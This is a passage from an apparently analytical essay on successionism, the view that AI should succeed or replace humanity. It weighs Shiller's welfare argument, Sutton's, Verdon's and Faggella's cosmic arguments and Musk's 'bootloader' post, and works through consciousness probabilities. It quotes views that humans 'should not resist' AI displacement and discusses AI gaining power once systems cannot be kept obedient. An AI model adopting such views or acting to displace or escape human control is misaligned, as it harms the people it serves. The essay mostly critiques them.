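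Procreative Beneficence is itself controversial. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu starts from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children and wrongly concludes that they must try to produce the best child possible. Shiller mostly avoids this objection because he deliberately leaves open how strong our reason for replacement is. He also prefers his own principle to Savulescu's because it counts the benefits to every later generation, which would be enormous if an artificial utopia could last indefinitely.

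### What Shiller does not propose

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't want anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end with a single generation that has only artificial children, or dwindle over many generations. His principle requires our sacrifice to be comparatively small, so the last humans would have to live in reasonable comfort. He thinks they could, since they would have each other and their artificial children for company.

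He also does not deny anyone the right to have biological children, and he says that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

With these limits, extinction would be very hard to bring about. If 99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people chose not to have children, the other 1% would number 80 million. If their population grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in under five centuries. A programme that respected everyone's choices would therefore probably lead to a smaller human population living beside an artificial one, which is closer to coexistence than replacement.

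### Three objections that Shiller considers

One objection is that imperfection makes our lives better, and that a life without struggle might be happy but shallow. Shiller grants that obstacles can add value, but replies that we could give artificial creatures obstacles too, even gambling problems or a hopeless love life, if those were good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. We also don't teach our children to mismanage money in order to make overcoming the problem more meaningful.

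A more practical objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and surroundings. He may be wrong, since building a conscious mind from nothing could be far harder than curing ageing. But he also replies that even perfected humans would need food and space, and artificial creatures might need much less of both. His argument therefore doesn't depend on human vices. It would also favour replacing morally perfect, ageless humans if they used too much land.

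The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be much more varied than we are, and that humans have been terrible for natural diversity anyway. He also doubts it would be fair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. Finally, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. This concession is sensible, but it conflicts with his thesis that *Homo sapiens* should go extinct.

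### Harming and failing to benefit

The most important step in the argument is from nonmaleficence to beneficence. People often say that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so damaging the future would be worse than failing to improve it. Shiller finds this distinction suspect. He thinks much of its appeal comes from a separate distinction, between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it. That second distinction doesn't help here because neither principle involves intentions.

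His better argument is about what it means to raise or lower the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose someone chooses between two policies, one leading to a population at welfare 9 and the other to a different population at welfare 5. She picks the second because it is slightly better for her. If we treat 9 as the default, she has damaged the future, but if we treat 5 as the default, she has only declined to be generous. Her options are the same either way, so it is hard to see how her choice could be wrong under one description and fine under the other.

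Shiller adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future. If we counted only the harms, we could hardly do anything.

A critic could reply that we owe future people only decent lives. On this view, burning coal would be wrong if it left people below that level, but we could decline to build a utopia without wronging anyone. Benefits that raised people to a decent life would still count, so ordinary policymaking could continue. This reply blocks Shiller's argument if ordinary human lives are decent. However, it also lets us lower future people's quality of life from 9 to 5 for a trivial gain, as long as 5 is decent, and most people would think that selfish.

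### Possible beings and replaceable lives

If we never build the artificial utopians, none of them will exist to miss out. Many people conclude that merely possible beings have no claims on us. But the same reasoning would exclude the people who will suffer from climate change, who are also merely possible at the moment, and then we couldn't explain why burning coal is wrong.

A more moderate view is that we have reason to ensure that whoever exists is well off, but no reason to create additional happy beings. This view may still support Shiller's argument. Someone will inherit the Earth whether or not humans are replaced, so we are like a couple who have already decided to have a child. The moderate view could therefore favour replacing 10 billion humans with 10 billion happier artificial beings, though it would provide no reason to create another 20 billion.

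Another worry is that Shiller treats lives as containers for welfare, so that a life with more welfare can always replace one with less. We don't think about people this way. A happier baby next door doesn't compensate a mother whose son has died. This objection would defeat his argument if he proposed killing anyone, but under his limits no living person is killed to make room for another. Instead, the series of human generations ends. Anyone who objects to that has to say what makes the series valuable apart from the lives in it.

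The only trait Shiller is sure artificial minds couldn't have is naturalness, meaning being a product of undirected nature, and he thinks it ad hoc to make that our chief virtue. He regards attachment to our own species as a bias, though defenders of partiality dispute this.

He recognises that some readers will find his conclusion so absurd that they take it as evidence against one of his assumptions. He thinks the most reasonable assumption to challenge is the one about minds, because we may never be able to know whether an artificial mind is conscious. But he warns that this position is precarious for anyone who strongly dislikes the conclusion, because better science could undermine it.

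### How likely would consciousness have to be?

Suppose that the available resources could support either 10 billion human lives at welfare 5 or 30 billion artificial lives at welfare 9. The total is 50 billion units of welfare for the humans and 270 billion for the artificial beings, if they are conscious. If they aren't, their total is zero. Let p be the probability that they are conscious. Expected welfare is equal when

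270p = 50

so p is about 19%. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected total welfare should choose replacement at any higher probability.

This threshold is low. The artificial beings would presumably share a basic design, so either all of them would be conscious or none would. At 19%, replacement means an 81% chance of a world in which nobody feels anything. Many people would refuse that gamble even though its expected value equals that of carrying on, and refusing would not be a mathematical mistake. Someone who cared about average welfare, and scored an empty world at zero, would compare 9p with 5 and need a probability of 56%.

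The calculation also assumes that conscious artificial lives would be good. A single design flaw could make all 30 billion miserable. If the beings are conscious but have a 20% chance of a welfare of −9 instead of 9, their expected welfare falls to 5.4 each, and the threshold rises to 31%. If the bad outcome is −30, their expected welfare is only 1.2 each, or 36 billion in total. Replacement would then be worse than carrying on even if the beings were certain to be conscious.

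Irreversibility matters even more. If people could bring humanity back, a mistaken replacement would cost only the time until someone discovered the mistake. If they can't, it is usually worth waiting to learn more. Suppose that waiting takes up 1% of the time the future will last, and that research then settles whether the artificial beings would be conscious. Humans would keep 50 billion units' worth of welfare during the wait and could then choose the better future. The expected value of waiting is

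(1% × 50) + 99% × [270p + 50(1 − p)]

which is more than 270p unless p is above 96%.

| Assumptions | Probability of consciousness needed to replace humans now |
|---|---|
| Conscious artificial lives are sure to be good | 19% |
| 20% chance that they are at −9 | 31% |
| 20% chance that they are at −30 | Replacement is never better |
| Good lives, no way back, research sure to settle the question | 96% |
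| Good lives, no way back, 10% chance that research settles it | 71% |

A person can accept everything Shiller says about value and still think we should wait. His argument doesn't require us to act quickly, and a slow decline in the human population would leave time to learn. But if no answer comes, the longer we wait, the more good artificial lives we may be giving up.

### What the evidence on consciousness can contribute

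Published estimates are both above and below 19%. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin report that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a probability of around 5–10% that language models of the time were conscious, and thought the probability of digital minds within a decade might rise to at least 25%.

Shiller has since worked on a more systematic approach. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts whether various systems had each of 206 possible indicators of consciousness, such as keeping an internal representation of oneself. They then assessed the answers from 13 perspectives on what consciousness is. Starting from a probability of one in six, the model gave a median probability of 8% that language models from 2024 were conscious. The evidence was 0.43 times as likely if they were conscious as if they weren't, so one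 would have to start at about 35% to remain above the 19% threshold.

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the 8%, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. The same model gives humans only 85%, since it ignores what we know first-hand about our own consciousness. In a discussion of *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a member of the team warned against using the results in rough calculations, and added that a conscious AI might not have experiences that mattered much to how we should treat it. The comparisons between perspectives are more useful. The median for the 2024 models was 57% on the perspective that emphasises complex cognition, but only 2% on the one that emphasises similarity to living things. People who hold the biological view may never reach 19% for any silicon successor, however intelligent it is.

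A team that set out to build successors would presumably try to make them conscious, so results for chatbots from 2024 don't tell us much about its chances. But the team might fail without noticing. Shiller himself later warned about this in *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* (2022). The easiest way to make a machine that seems conscious may not produce one that is. If the public grew attached to such machines before experts agreed on how to tell the difference, people could be very hard to persuade that their digital friends and relatives felt nothing. He called a future full of such "zombies" a cousin of existential risk. Waiting may therefore help less than the calculation implies, because by the time the evidence arrived, perhaps nobody would be willing to act on it.

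### Danaher's artificial offspring

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher reaches a milder conclusion for a different reason. He thinks we should create artificial successors because doing so would make our own lives more meaningful, whether or not it benefited them.

He builds on Scheffler's idea of a "collective afterlife", the life that goes on in this world after we die. Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. Most people think this would make many of their projects pointless. There is less reason to spend your life looking for a cure for cancer if nobody will be around to need it. In another case, nobody dies early, but everyone becomes infertile and no new people are born. Scheffler expects this to cause despair too, which suggests that we care about future people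 in general and not only about those we know.

Danaher argues that those who come after us needn't be human, as long as they share enough of our values and interests to carry on our projects. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He wants offspring with normal or slightly better than normal human abilities, because much cleverer beings might lose interest in what we care about. He concludes that we have reason to create artificial offspring, because we have reason to pursue whatever is most likely to secure a collective afterlife and they would be hardier than biological offspring. They wouldn't need air or water, could survive interstellar journeys, and would be less easily distracted from science and art. Creating them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy.

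Danaher's argument doesn't require human extinction. He allows for "two parallel tracks", one biological and one artificial, and says he isn't arguing for shutting down the biological one. His reasoning favours keeping both. If humans had an 80% chance of surviving some long period and artificial offspring had an independent 90% chance, the probability that at least one group survived would be 98%. Letting humans die out would reduce this to 90%. Humans are therefore a useful backup in Danaher's argument, whereas in Shiller's they compete with the successors for resources.

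The artificial track could endanger the human one. If creating artificial offspring cut our chance of survival from 80% to 20%, and the offspring had only a 60% chance, then the chance that at least one of the two survived would fall to 68%. Danaher replies that we should proceed carefully and shouldn't put the project ahead of everything else. He claims only that we have a reason to pursue it, which other considerations could outweigh.

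Danaher's answer to the worry that robot successors might not be conscious is less convincing. He says that we can't be certain that other humans are conscious either, and have to infer it from their behaviour. But other humans also have brains like ours, so we have much better evidence about our children than about a robot. Danaher can't dismiss the question of whether robots are conscious as irrelevant to meaning, because he favours the version of Scheffler's view on which the afterlife has to be real. As he notes, few of us would think that a pill that made us falsely believe in future generations would preserve the value of our lives. A false belief that our successors were conscious might be no better.

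He also repeats the asteroid case with an entirely artificial next generation, and expects us to feel the same despair when they die. Perhaps we would, but they are the only successors we have in that scenario, so our despair wouldn't show that we would have been just as happy to have them instead of human children.

### Which moral views support these conclusions

| Moral view | Should artificial beings replace humans? | Should we create artificial offspring? |
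|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | Yes, if their expected total is higher | Yes, if they add more welfare than they cost |
| Maximise average welfare | Yes, if their expected average is higher | Yes, if they raise the average |
| Only the interests of people alive now count | No reason to, but no objection if it is voluntary and painless | Yes, if Danaher is right about meaning |
| Avoid creating bad lives, with no reason to create good ones | No, and the same reasoning counts against having human children | Only if their lives are almost sure not to be bad |

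Maximising total welfare can justify replacements that even Shiller wouldn't recommend. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, compares a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs have more total welfare, so someone who maximises it has to prefer them. This is a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Shiller's thesis doesn't apply here because it requires the successors to have significantly better lives than ours.

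Lavazza and Vilaça defend humanity more directly. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore preserve them from extinction. If that value is absolute, no amount of artificial happiness can outweigh it, so the view prohibits replacement. It does not imply that humans are worth more than artificial minds, since artificial minds with the same three traits would seem to have the same value. It is also compatible with creating artificial offspring.

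Hendrycks proposes to value an outcome by multiplying each being's welfare by its connectedness, which is how much of an existing pattern it carries, and adding up the results. For a society, the pattern includes its history, relationships and projects. In the simplest version, the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, and everyone who carries a piece shares the credit for it equally. A trillion identical AIs would therefore get no more credit in total than one. Hendrycks thinks this weighting prevents replacement, since alien or generic AIs would share almost none of our history.

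But it doesn't prevent every kind of replacement. Because the credit is shared, the number of beings doesn't affect the calculation. If artificial successors at welfare 9 kept a fraction q of our society's pattern, their future would be worth 9q. If human descendants at welfare 5 kept a fraction h, theirs would be worth 5h. Replacement would be better whenever the successors kept more than five-ninths as much of the pattern as our own descendants would. Paperclip-makers would fail this test, but a civilisation of uploads, or of AIs that had grown up among us and cared about the same projects, might well pass it.

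## The argument from evolution and cosmic purpose

Shiller wants replacement only if the successors would live much better lives than ours. Some technologists instead welcome successors because they see machine intelligence as the next stage of a process that began with the first stars. They think people should help this process along, or at least stay out of its way. Their view combines a prediction that succession is coming with a judgement that it would be good, and they often move from the prediction to the judgement within a sentence.

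### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. When Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025, asked him about succession, he gave a four-step argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
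2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The augmented humans might be our own great-grandchildren, which makes this conclusion milder than it sounds.

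The middle steps look fairly safe. Step 2 is stronger than Sutton needs, since engineers have already trained systems that prove major theorems, even though the engineers don't understand very well how those systems think. Most of the doubt is about the first and last steps.

Humanity has no unified point of view, but governments that agree on little else have phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton needs the stronger claim that no agreement to stop short of superintelligence will ever hold, which is a prediction about politics. Some people in the industry doubt this prediction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

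Sutton himself opposes such agreements. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes how, at a 2025 conference in Edmonton, he criticised calls to pause AI or limit its computing power and recommended "decentralized cooperation" among people and machines with different goals. He may be right that central control is dangerous, but he can't treat the absence of an agreement as a law of nature while campaigning against one.

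People usually support step 4 by comparing humans with other animals. Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI would soon be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, and that "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge" (Teslarati, *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*). Among humans, though, the cleverest people rarely have the most power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't get to decide where to drop it. A superintelligent system that faithfully followed instructions would give power to whoever gave the instructions. So step 4 holds only if nobody can keep such systems obedient, or if people choose to stop trying. Both are quite possible, but neither follows from the machines' intelligence alone.

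"Inevitable over time" is also a weaker claim than it seems. If the chance of succession is 1% a year, succession is more than 99% likely within 500 years, and the average wait is 100 years. If treaties cut the chance to 0.1% a year, succession is still almost certain eventually, but the average wait is 1,000 years. People could therefore greatly influence when succession happens, and presumably who the successor is, even if they could never rule it out.

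### Where the prediction becomes approval

After giving his four steps, Sutton told Patel that he was "just trying to be realistic" and that some of the possible outcomes were bad. He added, "I do encourage people to think positively about it." None of the four steps supports thinking positively, so he gave two separate reasons for it.

One argument is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building a mind would be a triumph for that project. In the other, Sutton asks us to take "the point of view of the universe". He divides cosmic history into four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things.

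Sutton thinks the last transition matters because living things only replicate. Two parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how a brain works. But designers understand what they make and can change it quickly, and a designed AI could design further AIs. He thinks we should be proud of starting this.

In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton writes that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". This treats inevitability as a reason for approval, but the Sun will inevitably overheat the Earth, and nobody thinks we should embrace that. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a blunter version, in which he accepts that AIs might "displace us from existence" and adds that "we should not resist" the succession.

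Current AI does not fit easily into an age of design, because training a system is more like breeding dogs than building watches. Sutton considers large language models a dead end and expects better systems to learn continually from their own experience. But a system that learned most of what it knew after leaving the laboratory would depend even less on its designers' understanding.

Sutton also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship does very little to settle the question, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had any say over nuclear weapons or governments. Faggella used this point as an episode title in *Richard Sutton*, "Humanity Never Had Control in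 the First Place". Sutton added that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel responded that a Russian who was sick of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

By the end Sutton had agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This important concession is hard to reconcile with step 1, because if no authority can stop a few companies from building a successor, none can ensure that everyone else has agreed to it.

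### Faggella's flame

Daniel Faggella thinks a successor to humanity should be conscious as well as intelligent. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who heard him speak at the New York symposium, reported in Vox that he compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. Faggella thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and create blissful experiences and forms of moral value that we could never dream of, we should consider letting it. He thinks it is silly to try to preserve the human species as it is.

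The most interesting part of this argument is the idea that there are kinds of value we have not discovered. The small marine worms from which we probably descend could not have imagined friendship or music. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the point where we could attain everything worth having.

We would have to recognise a worthy successor in advance, but if its values were beyond our understanding, we couldn't tell its pursuit of them from pointless activity. A paperclip maximizer could claim that paperclips had a value we were too primitive to appreciate. A child can take it on trust that adults see something in opera because the child will grow up and be able to check, but humanity couldn't check its successor's values after going extinct.

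Faggella's metaphor also fits coexistence better than replacement, because a torch can light another torch without going out. To support replacement, he would need to add that there aren't enough resources for both humanity and its successors.

### Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics

The physicist Guillaume Verdon claims to find a direction in physics. Writing as "Beff Jezos", he helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He explained its basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

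Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", which holds that when energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. He infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into more entropy. Life does this well because it copies itself. Intelligence finds new sources of energy, and companies and markets coordinate many intelligent agents. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so Verdon thinks intelligence will have to move to non-biological hosts to reach it. He describes e/acc as following the "will of the universe" and having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

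The exponential comes from a real result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Roughly, if a process produces total entropy ΔS, then

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This helps explain why eggs break and don't unbreak. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with a different future. England's work does compare different outcomes, but how likely an outcome is also depends on how easily matter can get there. So the physics doesn't show that the future with the most entropy is the most likely one. It certainly doesn't show that it is the best one, or that we should hurry towards it.

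If the aim were to turn free energy into entropy, the Sun would already serve it far better than we do. It gives off energy about 20 trillion times as fast as human civilisation uses it, without any intelligence. Verdon would presumably reply that he cares about intelligence, not waste heat, and his notes do move from converting energy "to more entropy" to converting it "to utility". But utility isn't a quantity in thermodynamics, and by changing the word he goes from predicting an outcome to approving of it.

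One reader responded to the notes with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, saying it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor spends the rest of the appointment explaining the science of nitrogen. The science might all be correct, but it would not justify refusing to treat her.

Some of Verdon's arguments don't depend on the universe having a purpose. He cites Fisher's theorem, which is roughly that natural selection raises a population's average fitness in proportion to how much its members vary in fitness. He concludes that civilisation should keep its variety and allow many experiments. This is a reasonable argument for decentralisation, but a world of humans and AIs seems more varied than a world of AIs alone.

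Verdon also writes that if our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks", we would not be here. But a fork has two branches. When our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, both lines carried on, and both still exist. (The chimpanzees are not doing very well, mostly because of us, which is hardly reassuring.)

He also tells readers not to worry about "zombie" successors that feel nothing, because he thinks evolution would favor conscious ones. He gives no evidence for this, and if he is wrong, the process he wants to accelerate could end with no conscious beings left.

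### Rees's condition

The British cosmologist Martin Rees supports artificial successors on the condition that they are conscious. In *Martin Rees*, an interview from his "Worthy Successor" series, Faggella sums up Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". On this summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design, in which artificial minds build their own successors. On this view, the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future, not to lose our species.

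This view is more cautious than Sutton's, since Sutton's age of design would arrive whether or not the machines felt anything. But consciousness alone can't show that we should step aside. Hens are very probably conscious, and nobody thinks they should govern us. A conscious machine might also be cruel or miserable. The conclusion that we should step aside for conscious machines follows only if their future would be better than ours and we would be an obstacle to it.

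"Step aside" is also ambiguous. It could mean dying out, or it could mean giving up control of the wider universe while people go on living on Earth, which is much easier to defend.

### Who holds these views, and how openly

Most supporters are still careful about who hears them. To attend the New York symposium, Samuel had to agree to quote only the keynote speakers by name. Vox reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed asking AI to work out how to merge with humans and then taking it "off the leash". He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, since AIs had learned from human text.

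Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported in October 2025 on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who gives the name "cheerful apocalyptics" to people in the AI industry who would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. Sutton told Price he thought it would be OK for humans to go if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Price also cites Max Tegmark's account of a 2015 party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people hold such beliefs but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

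Nobody seems to have a good count of how many people hold these views. Attending a symposium doesn't prove agreement with its theme, as Brad Carson's attendance showed, and a journalist looking for startling opinions will probably find some. Support for e/acc is even harder to interpret. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online profile. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* notes that Verdon called his first announcement a bit of a "shitpost", and that the movement is clearer about what it opposes than what it wants. Many people who use the label may simply dislike regulation.

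### Musk's bootloader

In the most famous recent statement of the argument, Musk posted on October 5, 2026 that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then stops. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) traces Musk's use of the image. In 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just" the bootloader for digital superintelligence, though he thought it increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025 he repeated that this looked increasingly true, but left out the hope. The 2026 post was the first of the three to call the outcome a success.

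*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it "terrifying" and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace people with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off a mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to be claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning as a possible success but kept his concerns about safety.

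Musk's other remarks from that year fit the milder reading somewhat better. In the Economist interview, he put the chance that AI would contribute to human extinction at 10 to 20%, and said he had gone "from exhilaration to terror" about AI, sometimes within a day. He thought nobody could realistically stop the technology, so it was better to keep building and hope. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reports that, about two weeks after the post, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he could hardly imagine humans staying in control once there was a million times more digital than biological intelligence. He also told Isaacson he hoped AI would be nice to us, which assumes that humans survive.

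The post seems to approve of succession, but it doesn't say that humans should die out, and a bootloader stays on the disk after it has done its job. Still, "success condition" is an odd phrase for someone who only wants to make the best of something he can't prevent. It suggests that humanity's purpose is to launch a superintelligence.

### Four assumptions about the cosmos

Samuel identifies four assumptions behind this way of thinking: that the universe has a goal, that we can tell what it is, that beings rank from lower to higher, and that we have a duty to do whatever makes humans distinctive. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects all four.

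Sutton and Verdon assume that the universe has a goal, but physics and biology only describe what tends to happen. Rivers tend to run to the sea, but reaching the sea isn't a river's purpose, and someone who builds a dam isn't defying anyone's wishes. A religious believer could say that the goal is a creator's, but Sutton and Verdon don't argue this way, so it is unclear whose goal they think we would be serving.

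Even if the universe had a goal, its history wouldn't clearly show what that goal was. Someone might infer that it was beetles from their number of species, bacteria from how long they have flourished, or empty space from its volume. Sutton selects the one thread of cosmic history that leads to his own field. Even that thread doesn't suggest that designed minds will replace living ones. Planets didn't replace stars, and life on Earth still depends on both. If the fourth stage followed the pattern of the first three, designed minds would exist alongside living ones.

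Evolution is a branching process, so it doesn't arrange beings on a ladder. Bacteria are as much a product of the last four billion years as we are. We can rank beings by a particular ability, but the ranking changes with the ability. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could count as "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. Her low opinion of what AI can do has dated badly, but her objection doesn't depend on it. A machine that has proved the Riemann hypothesis is above us in mathematics, but ranking it above us overall requires deciding which abilities count and how much, and physics doesn't determine that.

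Being superior to others doesn't seem to entitle anyone to replace them. Most of us know people who are cleverer and kinder than we are, and we don't conclude that they should have our homes. The same reasoning applies if a defender imagines a machine that surpasses us at everything, including kindness, even though such a machine would deserve to rank high on any sensible scale.

One version of the argument holds that our distinctive abilities give us duties. According to BetaKit, Sutton thinks humans are here partly to build thinking machines, which will then become designers themselves. We do seem to be the only species on Earth that could build them. But we are also the only species that can build hydrogen bombs, and that is no reason to build more. As far as anyone knows, we are also the only species that can consider making its own successor and decide against it. If distinctive abilities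 created duties, it would be hard to say which of these abilities we should exercise.

Landymore also points out that people who hold these views treat humans as expendable, yet give them a central role in the history of the cosmos. If human survival has no cosmic importance, building AI presumably has none either.

Vallor also offers an explanation for the appeal of such views in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026). She argues that people are lonelier, more tired and less able to trust one another, and that some now present the resulting dislike of humanity as a more enlightened outlook. This may well explain why successionism is spreading now, but it doesn't refute successionism, because a belief that arises from loneliness can still be true.

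### The case without a cosmic purpose

The best reply is that successionists don't need most of the cosmic language. They can give up the will of the universe, the evolutionary ladder and humanity's special role, and claim only that a future led by AI would be better. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari, a critic of the posthuman ideal, considers this the only morally compelling reason anyone could give for becoming posthuman.

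Shiller defends a version of this case based on welfare, while *Passing The Torch* (2025) argues from the value of knowledge. Subjects like pure mathematics, cosmology and archaeology survive only where societies have wealth to spare and institutions willing to fund them, and historically those conditions haven't lasted. AIs could keep many copies of everything, ignore political fashions and work on a problem for as long as it took. So if preserving and extending such knowledge is the highest value, it may be preferable for AI to dominate the future, even at the expense of human continuity. The paper presents this conclusion as conditional and doesn't appeal to cosmic purpose.

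Without cosmic purpose, the argument needs three premises:

1. Some measure of value, such as welfare or knowledge, counts equally whoever has or produces it.
2. A future without humans would contain more of it than any future in which humans continued.
3. We ought to choose the future that contains the most, even if that means our own extinction.

The second premise is harder to support than successionists tend to notice, because the comparison has to include futures that humans and AIs share. AI archaeologists could do their work with people still around. And the bigger the successors' prospects, the smaller the share they would give up by leaving us alone. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy. A civilisation filling the galaxy could leave the whole planet to humans and lose almost nothing.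 Only someone who insisted on the last tiny fraction of possible value would need us gone. The cosmic scale that makes succession sound impressive therefore weakens the case for extinction, although it gives much less support to the claim that humans should keep control of everything else.

The first and third premises concern ethics more than evolution. Samuel rejects the first in Vox, writing that value is always value *to someone*, "and we're valuable to us". A successionist can answer that the successors would be valuable to themselves too, and might far outnumber us. So her point shows that value needs a valuer, but not that our valuing should count for more.

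*Why I am not a successionist* rejects the third premise with an analogy. Chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The paper argues that this would be quite unlike chimpanzees evolving into humans. It prefers a future for our actual descendants, even if that future came more slowly and contained less total value. It accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if extinction were almost certain anyway.

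Most successionists would also object to the sterilisation, so including it makes the story more persuasive than it should be. If the chimpanzees had a free choice instead, the only possible reason they ought to make way for the llamas would be that they should give no extra weight to their own kind.

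## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, who was then running Google, at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California, in July 2015. Page expected people to merge with machines. He thought many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", an insult meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

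Accounts of the exchange differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk sets it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk gave a harsher version in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Financiarul's *Dezvaluirea care zguduie Silicon Valley* notes that Musk had never told the story under oath before and that Page had not commented on it. The claim that Page was content with human extinction therefore rests on the word of Musk, his opponent in the argument.

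### The charge

The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals, where the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. If we treat two beings differently, there ought to be a difference between them that is relevant to the treatment. Whether someone feels pain is relevant to whether we may hit him, but his skin colour is not. Species membership is a fact about ancestry and genes, so it looks more like skin colour than like pain. Singer therefore wants us to consider each individual's own characteristics, such as whether it suffers or is aware of itself as lasting through time, and ignore its species.

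This extends easily to machines. An essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes technologists who think consciousness can exist in silicon as well as in biology, and is worth the same in either. *Longtermist EA's hidden human bias* criticizes effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible impartially, for assuming with little argument that humans in particular must survive.

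Even if preferring humans is a prejudice, that doesn't support the answer that Musk attributes to Page. Someone who counts humans and conscious AIs equally has as much reason to stop an AI from killing a person as to stop a person from deleting the AI. The charge of prejudice matters more for proposals like Shiller's, in which nobody dies early. If the successors would live better lives than humans, the main remaining objection to such a proposal may be that the successors aren't human.

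### Williams on the human point of view

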